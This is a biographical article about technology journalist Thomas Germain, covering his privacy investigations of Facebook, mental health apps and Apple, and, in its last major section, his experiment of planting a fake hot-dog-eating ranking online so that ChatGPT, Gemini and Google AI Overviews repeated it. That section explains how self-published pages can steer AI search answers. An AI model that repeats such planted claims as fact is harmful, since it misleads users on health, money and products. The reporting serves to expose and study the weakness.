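# Thomas Germain: a technology journalist's career at Consumer Reports, Gizmodo and the BBC

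## Education, jobs and beats

Thomas Germain is a technology journalist at the BBC. He writes the weekly column Keeping Tabs for BBC.com, the broadcaster's international website, and co-hosts The Interface, a weekly technology podcast. He joined the BBC in 2024 from the news site Gizmodo, and before Gizmodo he spent four years at Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation. He mainly covered privacy at both. In all three jobs he has tested technology companies' claims, most often that privacy settings work as described and that AI tools give reliable answers.

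### Columbia and Consumer Reports

Germain earned a degree in American studies at Columbia University in New York. While there, he was editor in chief of The Federalist, a satirical campus newspaper unconnected with the conservative web magazine of the same name, and interned at Consumer Reports. Roush (2022) reported these details in *Germain of Consumer Reports leaves for Gizmodo* on Talking Biz News, a trade site that covers business journalists' job changes, but did not date the degree or the internship.

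Germain joined the staff of Consumer Reports in June 2018, according to Roush's trade notice. The date comes from that notice rather than a first byline, but it is consistent with the masthead of Consumer Reports' *January 2019 Issue* (2019), which was in production in early November 2018 and lists him among the electronics editors.

Consumer Reports is a nonprofit membership organisation in Yonkers, New York, best known for rating products on a scale from 0 to 100. It buys everything it rates and accepts neither paid advertising nor free samples from manufacturers. The January 2019 issue contains ratings of treadmills, tablets and jarred pasta sauce, as well as a report on the organisation's lobbying, which it does openly. Consumer Reports had spent three years pressing for a California law that requires doctors to tell their patients when a medical board has put them on probation for certain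 kinds of misconduct. Its members in the state had also sent more than 20,000 emails supporting a law on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally.

The Consumer Reports masthead groups Germain and six other electronics editors with ten product testers and a "policy lead", Justin Brookman. The organisation was also putting more effort into software and data. In July 2019, a year after Germain arrived, it named Benjamin Moskowitz director of its new Digital Lab and advertised for staff including a test project leader and a deputy content editor (Consumer Reports, 2019). It had already led the development of the Digital Standard, a set of criteria for judging how well digital products protect their users. *Tech, and The Right to Privacy and Protection of Your Data* describes how Consumer Reports' advocates press companies and policymakers to give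 people more control over their personal data.

Germain covered several product categories as well as digital privacy and security, according to the biographical note under his Consumer Reports article *Mental Health Apps Aren't All As Private As You May Think*. Roush described the later part of the job as covering privacy, digital rights and life on the internet. Germain's title is "technology reporter" in the note and "senior technology reporter" in Roush's notice.

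The article on mental health apps is a fair example of how Consumer Reports worked. Researchers from its Digital Lab and the privacy research company AppCensus supplied the technical analysis, and Germain reported the story. This let him, with a degree in American studies, write from measurements instead of trusting what companies said in their privacy policies. The arrangement made the article less independent, since one of the experts it quotes is Brookman, the organisation's own advocate on privacy law. The article also includes the awkward disclosure that Consumer Reports itself uses Facebook's tracking technologies to market its products.

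*Tracking* means recording what a person does across apps or websites, usually to target advertising or study behaviour. Facebook might learn that someone uses a mental health app and combine that with their hobbies and location to choose which advertisements to show them. Tracking often depends on a *device identifier*, a string of characters unique to one phone, which lets companies link records from different apps. If a meditation app and a shopping app both send the same identifier to an advertising firm, the firm can work out that one person uses both, even if it never learns their name.

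Germain also investigated how common *dark patterns* are online. These are interfaces designed to steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a cookie notice with a large, bright "accept all" button and a small grey link for refusing, several screens deep. Dark patterns matter to privacy because a company can offer a genuine privacy setting but design the interface so that few people find it.

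According to Germain's biographical note at Consumer Reports, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, cited his work in "multiple actions". The note doesn't name them, so it is weak evidence on its own of how much his reporting mattered to any particular case.

### Gizmodo

Germain started at Gizmodo on 3 October 2022, going by Roush's notice from the day before. He stayed for about a year and a half, covering privacy, advertising technology and algorithms, and was a senior reporter by the time he left.

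Advertising technology is the software that companies use to buy, sell and target online ads. Much of the data it uses comes from tracking people. To a technology reporter, "algorithms" usually means the rules a platform uses to decide what each user sees, such as the order of videos in a feed. Germain could cover both subjects at Consumer Reports, but stories there naturally started with a product that a reader might buy or download. At Gizmodo, he covered the business behind those products as a separate beat.

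Gizmodo launched in 2002 and describes itself as one of the internet's first technology news blogs. It publishes reporting and commentary on technology, science and internet culture. It sells advertising, so Germain was covering an industry that helped to fund his own publication. Gizmodo had no equivalent of Consumer Reports' Digital Lab, so its reporters needed outside help to measure what data left a phone. For his reporting on Apple's privacy settings, Germain turned to independent security researchers.

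Germain's move to Gizmodo also changed what could happen after a story ran. Consumer Reports could publish a finding, put it to the company and then have its own advocates take it to lawmakers. Gizmodo had no advocacy arm, so what happened next was up to the companies, the courts and the regulators.

### The BBC

Roush (2024) reported on 29 March, in *Germain departing Gizmodo for BBC News*, that Germain was leaving Gizmodo to become a technology reporter for BBC News, but gave no start date.

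The BBC is Britain's public broadcaster, and British households pay for most of its domestic services through a licence fee. Germain's column appears on BBC.com, the website for readers outside Britain, and BBC Studios, the commercial arm that makes and sells programmes, produces his podcast. Much of his work is therefore aimed at an international audience.

That audience was growing when the BBC gave him a column. *BBC.com is expanding its tech coverage* (Roush, 2026) reports that the site's readership is up 12 per cent in North America and 13 per cent worldwide over 2025, with a record 77 million American visitors in September. These are the broadcaster's own publicity figures, but they suggest why it might want a weekly technology column from someone who had made his name at two American publications. The expansion came a month after BBC.com opened a health section, and it also included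 a series of stories on scientific and industrial uses of AI.

The BBC announced the column Keeping Tabs on 5 February 2026. The first instalment, about the AI that edits photographs inside phone cameras, was already online, so the column began that day or shortly before. By then Germain was a senior technology journalist. He was promoted at some point in the 22 months after his move, but the announcement does not include the date.

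The Interface followed a week later, on 12 February. RadioToday's *BBC Studios launches tech podcast The Interface* (2026) describes it as a weekly programme for listeners without specialist knowledge, available on BBC Sounds in Britain and on BBC.com elsewhere, with a video version on YouTube. Podcasting Today's *BBC Studios launches tech podcast The Interface for global audiences* summarises the careers of Germain's two co-hosts. Karen Hao is a former senior AI editor at MIT Technology Review and wrote the book *Empire of AI*. Nicky Woolf worked at the Guardian and the New Statesman and has made podcasts about online subcultures and extremism. Germain was the one with a background in consumer and privacy reporting.

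That line-up lasted one season. According to the episode notes for the BBC's *The Interface* (2026), the last Thursday programme with Hao and Woolf was on 25 June 2026, after a run of 20 weeks. When the show returned on Wednesday 30 September, Germain had a single co-host, Jessica Maddox, a professor at the University of Georgia who studies memes and internet culture. The notes give no reason for the change. The first season was advertised as having no guests, but the second featured the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen in its second week. Pod Engine's *The Interface* (2026), a directory entry based on the show's public feed, lists 31 episodes up to 25 November. It also dates the show's start to January, perhaps because a trailer went out before the launch.

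Germain is the only host to have stayed throughout. The notes for the September return list him as the BBC's "technology columnist", which seems to refer to Keeping Tabs rather than a new post.

His beat at the BBC is harder to summarize than his earlier ones, but it is roughly the systems behind everyday digital life. *Thomas Germain*, a profile that a media directory compiled from public sources, lists articles he wrote in July and August 2026 about robot baristas that ask for tips, household objects that block Wi-Fi, and family codewords that can defeat a scammer with a cloned voice. The BBC's Turkish, Spanish and Brazilian services also carried some of his pieces that summer. The profile's list is partial, and those two months may not be typical of the year.

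At Consumer Reports, Germain covered digital security as well as privacy, but he now usually avoids security stories, according to the notes to a November 2026 episode about hacked supermarket refrigerators. He made an exception for that story because he thought it mattered to listeners' daily lives, which seems to be how he now chooses subjects.

Following the BBC work also requires some terms that the privacy stories did not. A *chatbot* is a program such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that answers questions in ordinary language, sometimes after searching the web. A traveller who asks one whether to buy a rail pass gets advice instead of the page of links an older search engine would have returned. An *AI Overview* is the AI-written answer that Google shows above its ordinary search results, so a person may read the answer and never open a website.

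In both cases the answer may draw on pages written to influence it. *Search engine optimisation*, or SEO, means shaping web pages so that search engines, and now chatbots, rank or repeat them. A mattress company might publish its own list of the year's best mattresses, with its own model at the top, in the hope that Google will rank the list highly or a chatbot will repeat the verdict as advice. In ordinary search results, the reader can see that the list is on the company's website. A chatbot may include the same verdict in a fluent paragraph, so that the reader has to look for its source. Germain tested this weakness in February 2026 using an invented hot dog eating championship.

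## Privacy promises put to the test

For almost six years before his work on chatbots, Germain wrote mostly about whether privacy settings and privacy policies do what companies say they do. Phone owners can't easily check this themselves, because a switch on the screen moves whether or not it changes anything, and data leaves a phone without any visible sign. Checking takes modified phones or a panel of cooperative users, so Germain relied on other people's measurements for his best-known privacy stories.

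### Facebook's missing setting

Facebook introduced facial recognition in December 2010 to suggest names for the people in users' photos. Its software uses photos of each user to calculate and store a template of that person's face. To identify a face, it converts the face into a string of numbers and looks for a matching template. The original privacy setting, Tag Suggestions, let people stop Facebook from suggesting their names to friends. In December 2017 the company announced a stronger setting called Face Recognition. Switching it off deletes the user's template and opts them out of every feature that relies on the technology, including any that Facebook adds later.

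Consumer Reports noticed in June 2018 that some accounts still had only the old setting, and Facebook would not comment on the record. *Request to Investigate Facebook, Inc.'s Misrepresentations of its Face Recognition Setting* (McInnis, 2019) describes the test that followed in early May 2019. The organisation paid people through UserTesting, a service that records participants' screens, to log in to Facebook and look for the new setting. It dropped two people who lived abroad and one who did not finish, which left 31 users across the United States. Eight of them did not have the new setting. The researchers found no pattern in age, gender, phone or number of friends. They also recruited some users in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data, but Facebook did not seem to treat them differently.

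The eight users had Tag Suggestions instead. McInnis said that setting stopped Facebook from proposing a person's name but did not stop it from scanning photos or keeping a template. Facebook told Consumer Reports that either setting would opt a person out, although nothing on its site explained this. The company had also said publicly that the new setting was off by default. All four accounts Consumer Reports created for the test had Tag Suggestions switched on from the start.

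The Face Recognition setting seemed to work for users who had it. Consumer Reports downloaded the data archives of several accounts and found a file that looked like a face template only in those with the setting switched on. The broken promise was therefore about which users had the setting.

The result, eight out of 31, came from a small sample. In The Daily Dot's report, Bobby Richter, then head of privacy testing at Consumer Reports, inferred only that "many Facebook users may be affected". Even for a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be between about 14 and 43 per cent. McInnis put Facebook's American users at roughly 190 million, so that would be 27 million to 82 million people.

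Consumer Reports' *Facebook Updates Facial Recognition Settings After CR Investigation* describes how Facebook responded that September and carries Germain's author note. He probably also wrote the May article that announced the finding, but his byline on it is unconfirmed.

### From the complaint to the shutdown

Katie McInnis, a policy counsel at Consumer Reports, sent the results to the FTC on 20 May 2019 and asked it to investigate. She argued that Facebook had deceived its users and broken a 2011 agreement with the agency not to misrepresent how far people could control their information. She pointed to earlier cases about privacy controls that did not do what users expected, including one involving Chitika, an online advertising company whose opt-out silently expired after ten days.

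Two months later, on 24 July, the FTC (2019) announced that Facebook would pay a record $5 billion for violating the order that came out of that agreement. One of several charges concerned users who still had Tag Suggestions after April 2018, and so had facial recognition on without choosing it. World Privacy Forum's *Highlights of the FTC and DOJ Facebook complaint and order* puts their number at about 60 million. Consumer Reports' eight users were in the same position. The settlement also required Facebook to get opt-in consent before using face templates in ways it had not already told people about.

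Consumer Reports announced in *FTC-Facebook Settlement* that the FTC had cited the organisation's investigation. According to the same statement, the FTC had been investigating Facebook for a year, so the inquiry was well under way before McInnis wrote to the agency. Her complaint may have strengthened the facial recognition charge.

Facebook changed the default on 3 September 2019. Morris (2019) reported in *Facebook Is Turning Off Facial Recognition Features By Default* that users would have to agree before the company activated facial recognition. The change applied to new users and to those who had only Tag Suggestions. People who already had the newer setting kept their current choice, and Biometric Update noted that they would not get a notice. Facebook described the change as the last phase of a "long-planned deprecation" of the old setting. McInnis was disappointed that consumers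 "had to wait for a complaint from the FTC".

Facebook shut down its whole facial recognition system in 2021. Publicity for The Interface overstates Germain's role by crediting his investigations with leading Meta, Facebook's parent company, to delete facial recognition data for more than a billion people. The FTC's order required consent for new uses of the templates but did not require Facebook to delete them all, and the shutdown came about two years after the settlement. Facebook was also under pressure from a class action over the same templates, which dates from 2015. A judge ruled on whether that case could proceed as a class in April 2018, before Consumer Reports noticed the missing setting.

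Consumer Reports made a more careful claim when the system closed. *CR applauds Facebook for eliminating use of controversial facial recognition technology* described the organization's complaint as one of several that the FTC had cited in 2019. This suggests that Germain's reporting was part of an effort that helped regulators press Facebook on consent, but nothing documented connects his reporting directly to the decision to delete the data.

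### Mental health apps

The researchers needed only a web browser for the Facebook test, because they were looking for a control that should have been on the screen. Germain's 2021 article on mental health apps was about data that users never see. It was based on a technical report that Nguyen, Richter and colleagues published on 17 December 2020. They thank Germain for his contribution, but he is not one of the four authors.

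They started with 25 mental health and meditation apps and chose seven: 7 Cups, BetterHelp, MindDoc, Sanity & Self, Talkspace, Wysa and Youper. They favoured popular apps and gave extra attention to those that shared several identifiers with outside companies. The seven are therefore not a representative sample and may look worse than a random selection would.

The researchers ran the apps on specially programmed Android phones and recorded which companies received data. BetterHelp, Sanity & Self, Talkspace and Wysa sent data to Facebook. Youper told Consumer Reports that it also shared data with Facebook, although the researchers did not observe this.

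Some of the apps also undercut one of the phone's privacy controls. Android gives each phone an Advertising ID, which the owner can reset to make tracking harder, and a more persistent Android ID. Nguyen and colleagues found MindDoc sending both in a single message to Branch, an analytics service. After a reset, a company that has received both can recognise the phone by its Android ID and attach the new Advertising ID to the old record. Google's guidelines advise developers not to link the two without explicit consent.

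The apps' privacy policies were a poor guide to where data went. Talkspace's policy mentioned Facebook and Twitter, but during the tests its app sent data to Facebook and four companies that the policy left out: Mixpanel, AppsFlyer, New Relic and Braze. Six of the seven apps sent data to companies missing from their policies. The testers did not see the seventh, 7 Cups, contact any outside company.

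HIPAA, the 1996 US law on health privacy, covers only insurers, healthcare providers and the contractors who handle data for them. If a patient tells a psychologist "I'm depressed", HIPAA restricts what the psychologist can do with that information, but it does not apply if the same person types those words into an app with no connection to a provider or insurer.

Some of the seven apps fell partly under HIPAA and partly outside it. Talkspace and BetterHelp mainly arrange therapy, and both told Consumer Reports that they follow HIPAA. But Talkspace's general counsel said the protection begins once a client has a relationship with a therapist, so someone browsing the app may not have it yet. Facebook had not signed a contract with any of the seven developers of the kind HIPAA requires between a provider and its business partners. It said that it did not use medical symptoms to target advertisements,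 but it did not treat a person's use of a mental health app the same way.

The companies mostly replied that they shared little data. BetterHelp's president said Facebook could use the data only in aggregate. Talkspace said the data it shared covered only what people did before they started therapy. Sanity & Self did not respond, and the other six companies said nobody paid them for user information.

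Several companies also made changes or promised to. After the first tests, Wysa began to obscure the identifiers it sent to Facebook, and it later clarified its privacy policy. MindDoc said it would explain more clearly how it shared data with outside companies and researchers. Youper promised to revise its policy but gave no details. Wysa's change to the identifiers is the most useful, because it altered the data itself and testers could check it with a second test.

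A test like this can show what data leaves the phone and where it goes first, but not what the recipient does with it or what an app's own servers pass on later. 7 Cups' privacy policy, for example, allows sharing with outside companies, so its clean result may only mean that any sharing happened where the testers couldn't see it. The results also describe the apps only at the time of testing. Youper withdrew its Android app between the first tests in August 2020 and the follow-up that December, so the researchers could not test it again.

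### Health websites, dark patterns and the FTC

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for dark patterns in the apps. MindDoc's chatbot asked users to "agree to the processing of my data", and agreeing let the company send their health data to universities and other research partners. MindDoc called the data anonymous without explaining what that meant. Youper asked for the same kind of permission through a switch that was plainly explained and off by default. In Sanity & Self, which the researchers describe as an app for teenage girls, the "private account" option was off by default, so other users could see a new member's location and session history unless she turned it on.

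Germain's work on dark patterns went beyond these seven apps, and he also investigated how health-related websites share sensitive personal data. His author note mentions both subjects but gives no findings. The note also mentions FTC actions without naming them. One is presumably the 2019 Facebook settlement, though Consumer Reports says the citation in that case was of its own complaint.

### Apple's analytics switch

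In November 2022, Germain reported in Gizmodo that Apple's own iPhone apps kept sending detailed usage data even when users turned off a setting called Share iPhone Analytics. Apple had told users that turning it off would "disable the sharing of Device Analytics altogether". *Apple Is Tracking You* (Dissent, 2022), a post on the privacy blog PogoWasRight, reproduced the opening of the story under his name on 9 November. Gizmodo published several follow-ups, though Germain may not have written all of them.

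Tommy Mysk and Talal Haj Bakry, who work together at the software company Mysk, made the discovery. They monitored the data that the App Store sent to Apple with the analytics setting on and then off. The app sent the same data both times, including what the user tapped on, which apps they searched for, which advertisements they saw and how long they looked at each page.

At Gizmodo's request, the two researchers tested other iPhone apps, and Gizmodo reported that Apple Music, Apple TV, Books, the iTunes Store and Stocks behaved in much the same way. Stocks sent Apple a list of the shares the user was watching and the news articles they had seen in the app. Health and Wallet, which hold some of the most sensitive information on the phone, sent no analytics data.

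The evidence was stronger for old software than for new. To read the data, the researchers used a *jailbroken* iPhone, one with Apple's restrictions removed, running iOS 14.6. On an ordinary phone with iOS 16, then the current version, encryption hid the contents. The researchers could see only that the same apps sent similar packets to the same Apple addresses at the same times, and that the privacy settings made no difference. The newer phone was probably sending the same information, but they could not confirm it.

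Later that month Mysk and Bakry found that the analytics data included an identifier tied to the user's Apple account, and so to their name, email address and phone number. According to Apple's *Device Analytics & Privacy*, the company either does not log personal data, protects it with privacy techniques or removes it from reports "before they're sent to Apple". Gizmodo acknowledged that Apple might separate the identifier from the rest of the data on arrival. The researchers could not check this because, like Consumer Reports, they could not follow data beyond the phone. But if the identifier counts as personal data, removing it on arrival would not meet a promise to remove it before sending.

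Apple said nothing to Gizmodo, but in early 2023 it told The Hollywood Reporter that it never shared identifiable information with third parties and that it kept advertising data separate from personal identifiers. Gizmodo, which had by then asked the company for an explanation eight times, pointed out that this did not account for the main finding, that the switch had no visible effect.

The first lawsuit came within days of Germain's story. Bursor & Fisher's *Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed on 10 November for Elliot Libman, a New York iPhone owner, cites the Gizmodo article for its central allegation that the setting did nothing. The link between the article and this lawsuit is much clearer than the link between Germain's work and Facebook's deletions. By early 2023, at least 12 class actions were under way.

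Libman's lawyers also relied on a second setting, "Allow Apps to Request to Track", but that part of the case failed. In September 2024 Judge Edward Davila ruled that the setting plainly concerned tracking across other companies' apps and websites, not Apple's collection of data from its own apps, as MediaPost's *Apple Defeats Portions Of Suit Over App Data* explains. But he let some of the claims about the analytics setting go ahead.

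On 20 January 2026, Judge Davila dismissed a revised set of privacy claims under California and Pennsylvania law. According to National Law Review's *Second Bite of the Apple* (2026), he reasoned that an app has to send Apple some data to work, since the App Store can't answer a search without receiving the search terms. He therefore found it "objectively unreasonable" to expect that turning the setting off would stop all usage data from being sent. He also held that the plaintiffs had not shown which data the apps could do without.

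That second point exposes a gap in the original test. Mysk and Bakry showed that the switch did not change the data they could observe, but they did not separate the data Apple needed from the data it merely wanted. It is hard to see why the App Store would need to know how long someone looked at a page, but a court still needs evidence that it doesn't, and comparing the traffic with the switch on and off does not provide that evidence.

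Part of the case survived, although Courthouse News' *Apple notches win with dismissal of data privacy class action* gives the impression that all of it was over. Mealey's' *Dismissal Order Trims Claims In Class Case Over Apple's Shared Analytics Setting* (2026) lists the surviving claims as breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith that goes with a contract, and claims under New York, New Jersey and Illinois law. Poritz (2026), in *Apple Beats California Privacy Law Claims in Data Tracking Suit*, also lists unjust enrichment, but Mealey's and Fisher Phillips' *After Apple* (2026) both report that Davila dismissed that claim.

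The plaintiffs had until 18 February 2026 to revise the dismissed claims. Davila's January ruling did not decide whether Apple had broken its promise about the analytics switch. The contract claim is closest to Germain's original question, because it depends on what Apple told customers the setting would do.

### Hartzog's objection to consent

All of this reporting is based on the assumption that a working privacy control is worth having. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor who specialises in privacy, challenges that assumption for facial recognition in *Why You Can't Really Consent to Facebook's Facial Recognition*. He treats the setting that Consumer Reports found to be missing as a symptom of a larger problem, which is that technology companies leave people feeling powerless even when they say they are doing more to protect them. He accepts that keeping facial recognition off by default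 is good design but, as the title indicates, argues that even people who deliberately turn it on have not meaningfully consented.

Users who turned on Facebook's Face Recognition setting for help with tagging photos also agreed to features that the company had not yet added, and they could not know what those would be. Facebook held patents on using the technology to recognise people's emotions and to link shoppers in stores to their social media accounts, although it told Consumer Reports that it did not use facial recognition for marketing.

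If Hartzog is right, a setting can pass every test in this kind of reporting and still serve its users poorly. Consumer Reports found that eight users had no Face Recognition switch and that the switch seemed to work for those who had it, but neither finding shows whether anyone understood the choice. The tests are still worth running, because consent means even less when the switch is missing or does nothing. But they can't show whether a company should offer the choice at all.

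## The hot dog experiment and the reliability of AI answers

For his best-known test at the BBC, Germain published a false article on his own website in February 2026, then asked chatbots about its subject. The test needed none of the modified phones or test panels used for his privacy stories.

### The invented championship

Germain got the idea from Lily Ray, vice president of SEO strategy and research at the marketing agency Amsive. She told him that many businesses were changing what AI tools tell people just by publishing articles on their own sites. In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a Scientific American podcast interview, Germain said he wanted to find out whether it was that easy. He picked a silly subject to draw attention to the problem. He thought naming himself the best technology reporter might be unethical.

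Germain spent about 20 minutes writing "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". The article claimed that competitive hot dog eating was popular among technology reporters and ranked them by their results at the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which does not exist. Germain put himself first, with seven and a half hot dogs, followed by some invented reporters and real ones who had given permission.

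Within 24 hours the ranking appeared in ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews. Google's version repeated it nearly word for word, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, did not repeat it. Gizmodo suggested that Claude was either more discerning or slower to pick up the page, but a single test can't show which explanation is right.

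Some of the answers noted that the article might be a joke. Landymore reports in *It’s Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* that Germain then added "this is not satire" to the page. This seemed to Germain to help, but his impression was not based on a count of answers before and after the change.

Germain ran a second test with a made-up list of traffic police officers who excel at hula-hooping. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* quotes him as saying that chatbots were still praising Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez when he last checked. Kendra Pierre-Louis typed the question into Google while interviewing him for Scientific American. The AI Overview told her that Rodriguez, of Miami, could manage traffic while keeping three hoops spinning, and it also recommended a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland. Her search showed that the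 false answers were reaching people other than Germain.

### A web search, not retraining

A chatbot can draw on its training data and on the live web. The training data is the huge body of text from which developers build the model. Training takes weeks or months, and the finished model does not change when somebody publishes a new page. Many chatbots also search the web when a question comes in and pass the text of the results to the model, which generates an answer from it. Engineers call this method *retrieval-augmented generation*.

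eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* explains Germain's result by live search, and the timing supports that. Google and OpenAI are very unlikely to have both retrained their models on a little-visited personal website within a day.

Some accounts misdescribed how the experiment worked. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, covered it on his blog, Schneier on Security, in a post titled *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). Gizmodo also wrote that companies were scraping the web and feeding new information into the model without vetting it. In the comments on Schneier's post, a reader named Clive Robinson described a similar test of his own and attributed the effect to retrieval.

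The source of a falsehood affects how it can be fixed. A falsehood in the training data can persist until developers train a new model, but one that comes from a search can disappear overnight if the page goes offline, the search engine demotes it or better pages appear. Google has long experience of demoting bad pages.

### Health, money and two borrowed figures

Germain also reported several cases more serious than the hot dog joke. A cannabis gummies brand had got AI tools to repeat its false claim that its products were "free from side effects". Harpreet Chatha, who runs the SEO consultancy Harps Digital, showed him Google's AI results for "best hair transplant clinics in Turkey", which relied on press releases from paid distribution services. The answer about the best companies for gold IRAs, which are American retirement accounts that hold gold, also came from press releases. Germain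 told Scientific American that he had found AI-written reviews of a medical product that drew on a company's fake study.

These cases are closer to real harm than the hot dog experiment, but they are weaker as experiments. Germain could match the answers to promotional pages, but he could not show what the tools would have answered without those pages.

He also misdescribed his main statistic for the scale of the problem. He told Scientific American that in "something like 44 percent of cases" ChatGPT cites a blog post in which a company ranks itself first. The number appears to come from *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?* (Allsopp, 2025), a study for the SEO software company Ahrefs. Allsopp gave ChatGPT 750 prompts asking for the best software, products or agencies, and sorted the 26,283 links in the responses by type of page. "Best of" blog lists made up 43.8 per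 cent of the links, but that figure includes lists by publishers with no product in the ranking.

In a separate count, Allsopp found that a recommended company's own list appeared for 34 per cent of software prompts, 17.2 per cent of agency prompts and 4 per cent of product prompts. Germain's figure is therefore somewhat too high for software and about eleven times too high for products.

Peec AI, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, published a much lower estimate for software reviews. Across six AI platforms, about 11 per cent of 232,000 citations went to lists that ranked the publisher's own product first. For ChatGPT, the share was 3.6 per cent. The two studies' results differ at least partly because Peec AI counted citations, while Allsopp counted prompts with at least one such list. Allsopp's prompts produced about 35 links each, so a single self-promotional list would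 make up only about 3 per cent of a prompt's links.

Germain's other figure is harder to trace because he did not name a source. He said that since AI Overviews arrived, the traffic Google sends to other websites had fallen by as much as 70 per cent for certain kinds of searches. His BBC article instead cited a study that found people were 58 per cent less likely to click a link when an AI Overview appeared above it, a figure Landymore repeats. Both could be right, since 70 per cent was his upper limit for some searches. Pearl (2026), in *If You're Reading This, You're Probably an AI Bot*, cites a similar finding from a study by the newsletter Growth Memo, that 75 per cent of people who end up in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, stay there instead of moving on to the web.

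### From an invented subject to a contested one

Nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Gizmodo pointed out that Google's search data for the topic was a flat line, which made it easy for one page to dominate. The experiment shows that AI tools will repeat a lone, unsupported source with little or no warning, but not that one page can outweigh hundreds that disagree with it.

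After reading Germain's story, Katie Notopoulos, a technology reporter at Business Insider, published a rival article that put herself first, based, as he recalled it, on a later contest in Paris. The chatbot she asked still named Germain as champion. He thought the main reason was that his claim now appeared on more pages: his original post, several blog posts and his own BBC article, which repeated the ranking while explaining that it was false. If he is right, debunking a false claim can help keep it in circulation, and the trick gets harder once a subject has any coverage.

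Makosiewicz (2026), in *Self-Promotional Content Works*, tested this more systematically, also for Ahrefs. The company published 34 pages promoting either its new conference, Ahrefs Evolve, or its established software, then tracked 9,886 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot between February and May 2026. The conference gained 72 mentions in cases where the same assistant had not previously mentioned it in answer to the same question. Of these, 82 per cent were in answers that cited one of the company's own pages. For the established software, the share was only 6 per cent, because the assistants already had plenty of other sources.

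Even for the Evolve conference, the effect was inconsistent. Among answers that cited a page promoting it, 43 per cent left it out and recommended other events. Ray had found the same pattern in AI Overviews, which often cited a company's list and then recommended a different brand. Evolve appeared in 66.4 per cent of answers about the best SEO conferences but in only 15.8 per cent of those about marketing conferences, a much broader field. Because Evolve is a real SEO conference, the study measured the effect of promotion rather than of false claims.

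Germain's result therefore probably applies best to narrow questions with few independent sources, which are common in health and finance. Thousands of pages discuss the side effects of cannabis, but perhaps only the manufacturer has written about the side effects of one brand of gummies. Many pages cover hair transplants in Turkey, but many of them are advertising, and having more pages offers little protection if most of them come from people selling something.

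### Whether it was a hack

The headline of Germain's BBC article said he had "hacked" ChatGPT and Google's AI, but he did not break into either system or access anything private. Gizmodo put the word in quotation marks and called the method a modern SEO trick.

The trick has a long history. Fortune (2024) recalls the "Google bombing" of the 2000s, when pranksters linked the words "miserable failure" on their own websites to George W. Bush's official biography until Google returned it as a result for that phrase. Google changed its algorithm in 2007 to stop this. "Manipulation" would be a more exact word for what Germain did, though "hack" is fair in the loose sense of a clever shortcut.

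Ray told the BBC that AI chatbots are much easier to trick than Google was two or three years ago. Allsopp's data complicates that comparison because the same material is common in ordinary search. Of 250 Google results pages for "best software" searches, 169 included a list whose publisher ranked itself first.

### Replies, repeat tests and new rules

Germain said Google and OpenAI both told him they knew about the problem and were working on it. He accepted that neither company wants its tools to give bad answers, but many of the critics he interviewed thought the companies were doing too little.

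The hot dog answers soon changed. When Gizmodo repeated the question, Google's AI Overview no longer named any journalist, and ChatGPT offered a hypothetical ranking led by the technology journalist Kara Swisher. When pressed, ChatGPT called Germain's title fake and linked to his blog post and some of the coverage. eDiscovery Today got a similar made-up list from ChatGPT, while Gemini described Germain's article as satire designed to test AI search. But The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reported on 24 February that the trick still worked on AI Overviews. Such disagreements are less surprising given Makosiewicz's data, in which the assistants cited a page on only about one in three days between its first and last citation.

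Gizmodo took the new answers as a sign that the companies had noticed the hoax. They may have, but by then a search for hot-dog-eating journalists would also have turned up articles about the hoax, which could have changed the answer on their own. The traffic officers are a better test because they got less publicity. Pierre-Louis got her false answer after the BBC story came out, which suggests that either Google or the news coverage had corrected one result without fixing the underlying weakness.

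In May 2026, Google changed its spam policy to explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search. Gizmodo reported that offending sites could rank lower or disappear from results. Google told eWeek that the new wording only clarified rules it already enforced. PPC Land, a marketing news site, was sceptical, and noted that Google has often introduced spam rules before it could detect violations at scale.

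A spam update followed in June. TechWyse's *Google's June Spam Update Is Complete* treats it as relevant to AI answers because of the policy wording, but that wording isn't evidence that the update made them more reliable. Peec AI had seen no general correction between December 2025 and February 2026, but its study ended before the new policy. Makosiewicz's tracking stopped on 31 May, so it doesn't cover the June update either. In that tracking, Microsoft's Copilot mentioned Evolve more often over time, rising from 39 per cent of its answers in March to 65 per cent in May.

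### His advice to users

Germain's main criticism is that companies released these tools without many basic safety checks. Besides his own test, he pointed to the launch of AI Overviews in 2024, when Google's AI recommended using glue to keep cheese on a pizza and eating a small rock every day. These failures are good evidence that any checks were inadequate, but they don't show which checks the companies ran.

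Germain called AI tools "incredibly useful" in some cases and suggested considering the type of question before asking it. AI should do well on Plato's main ideas, because many sources agree about them. He trusts it less for product recommendations, recent news and local businesses. For health, money or anything else with serious consequences, he advises finding and checking the original source. People can also add "-AI" to a Google search to remove the AI answer, or use a search engine without one.

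This advice is sensible but can be hard to follow. Pierre-Louis told Germain that she often couldn't find the AI's claim on the page it linked to, and he agreed that sometimes it isn't there. Some sources never appear as links. When Perplexity retrieved one of the pages promoting Ahrefs' conference, it didn't cite the page 76 per cent of the time. Germain also doubted that the average person would take extra steps to guard against an occasional error, so he puts most of the responsibility on the companies.

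### Section 230 and the company's own words

Germain saw some hope in the law. Section 230, a US law, generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. He argued that an AI answer is different because "the company is talking to you directly", so the company could be responsible for mistakes in a way that a search engine never was.

Recent legal commentary tends to support his view. Section 230 protects a service from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, argues that text a chatbot generates is not protected, and reports that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to it. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) calls AI Overviews "far less nuanced" than social media feeds, where algorithms arrange what other people have written.

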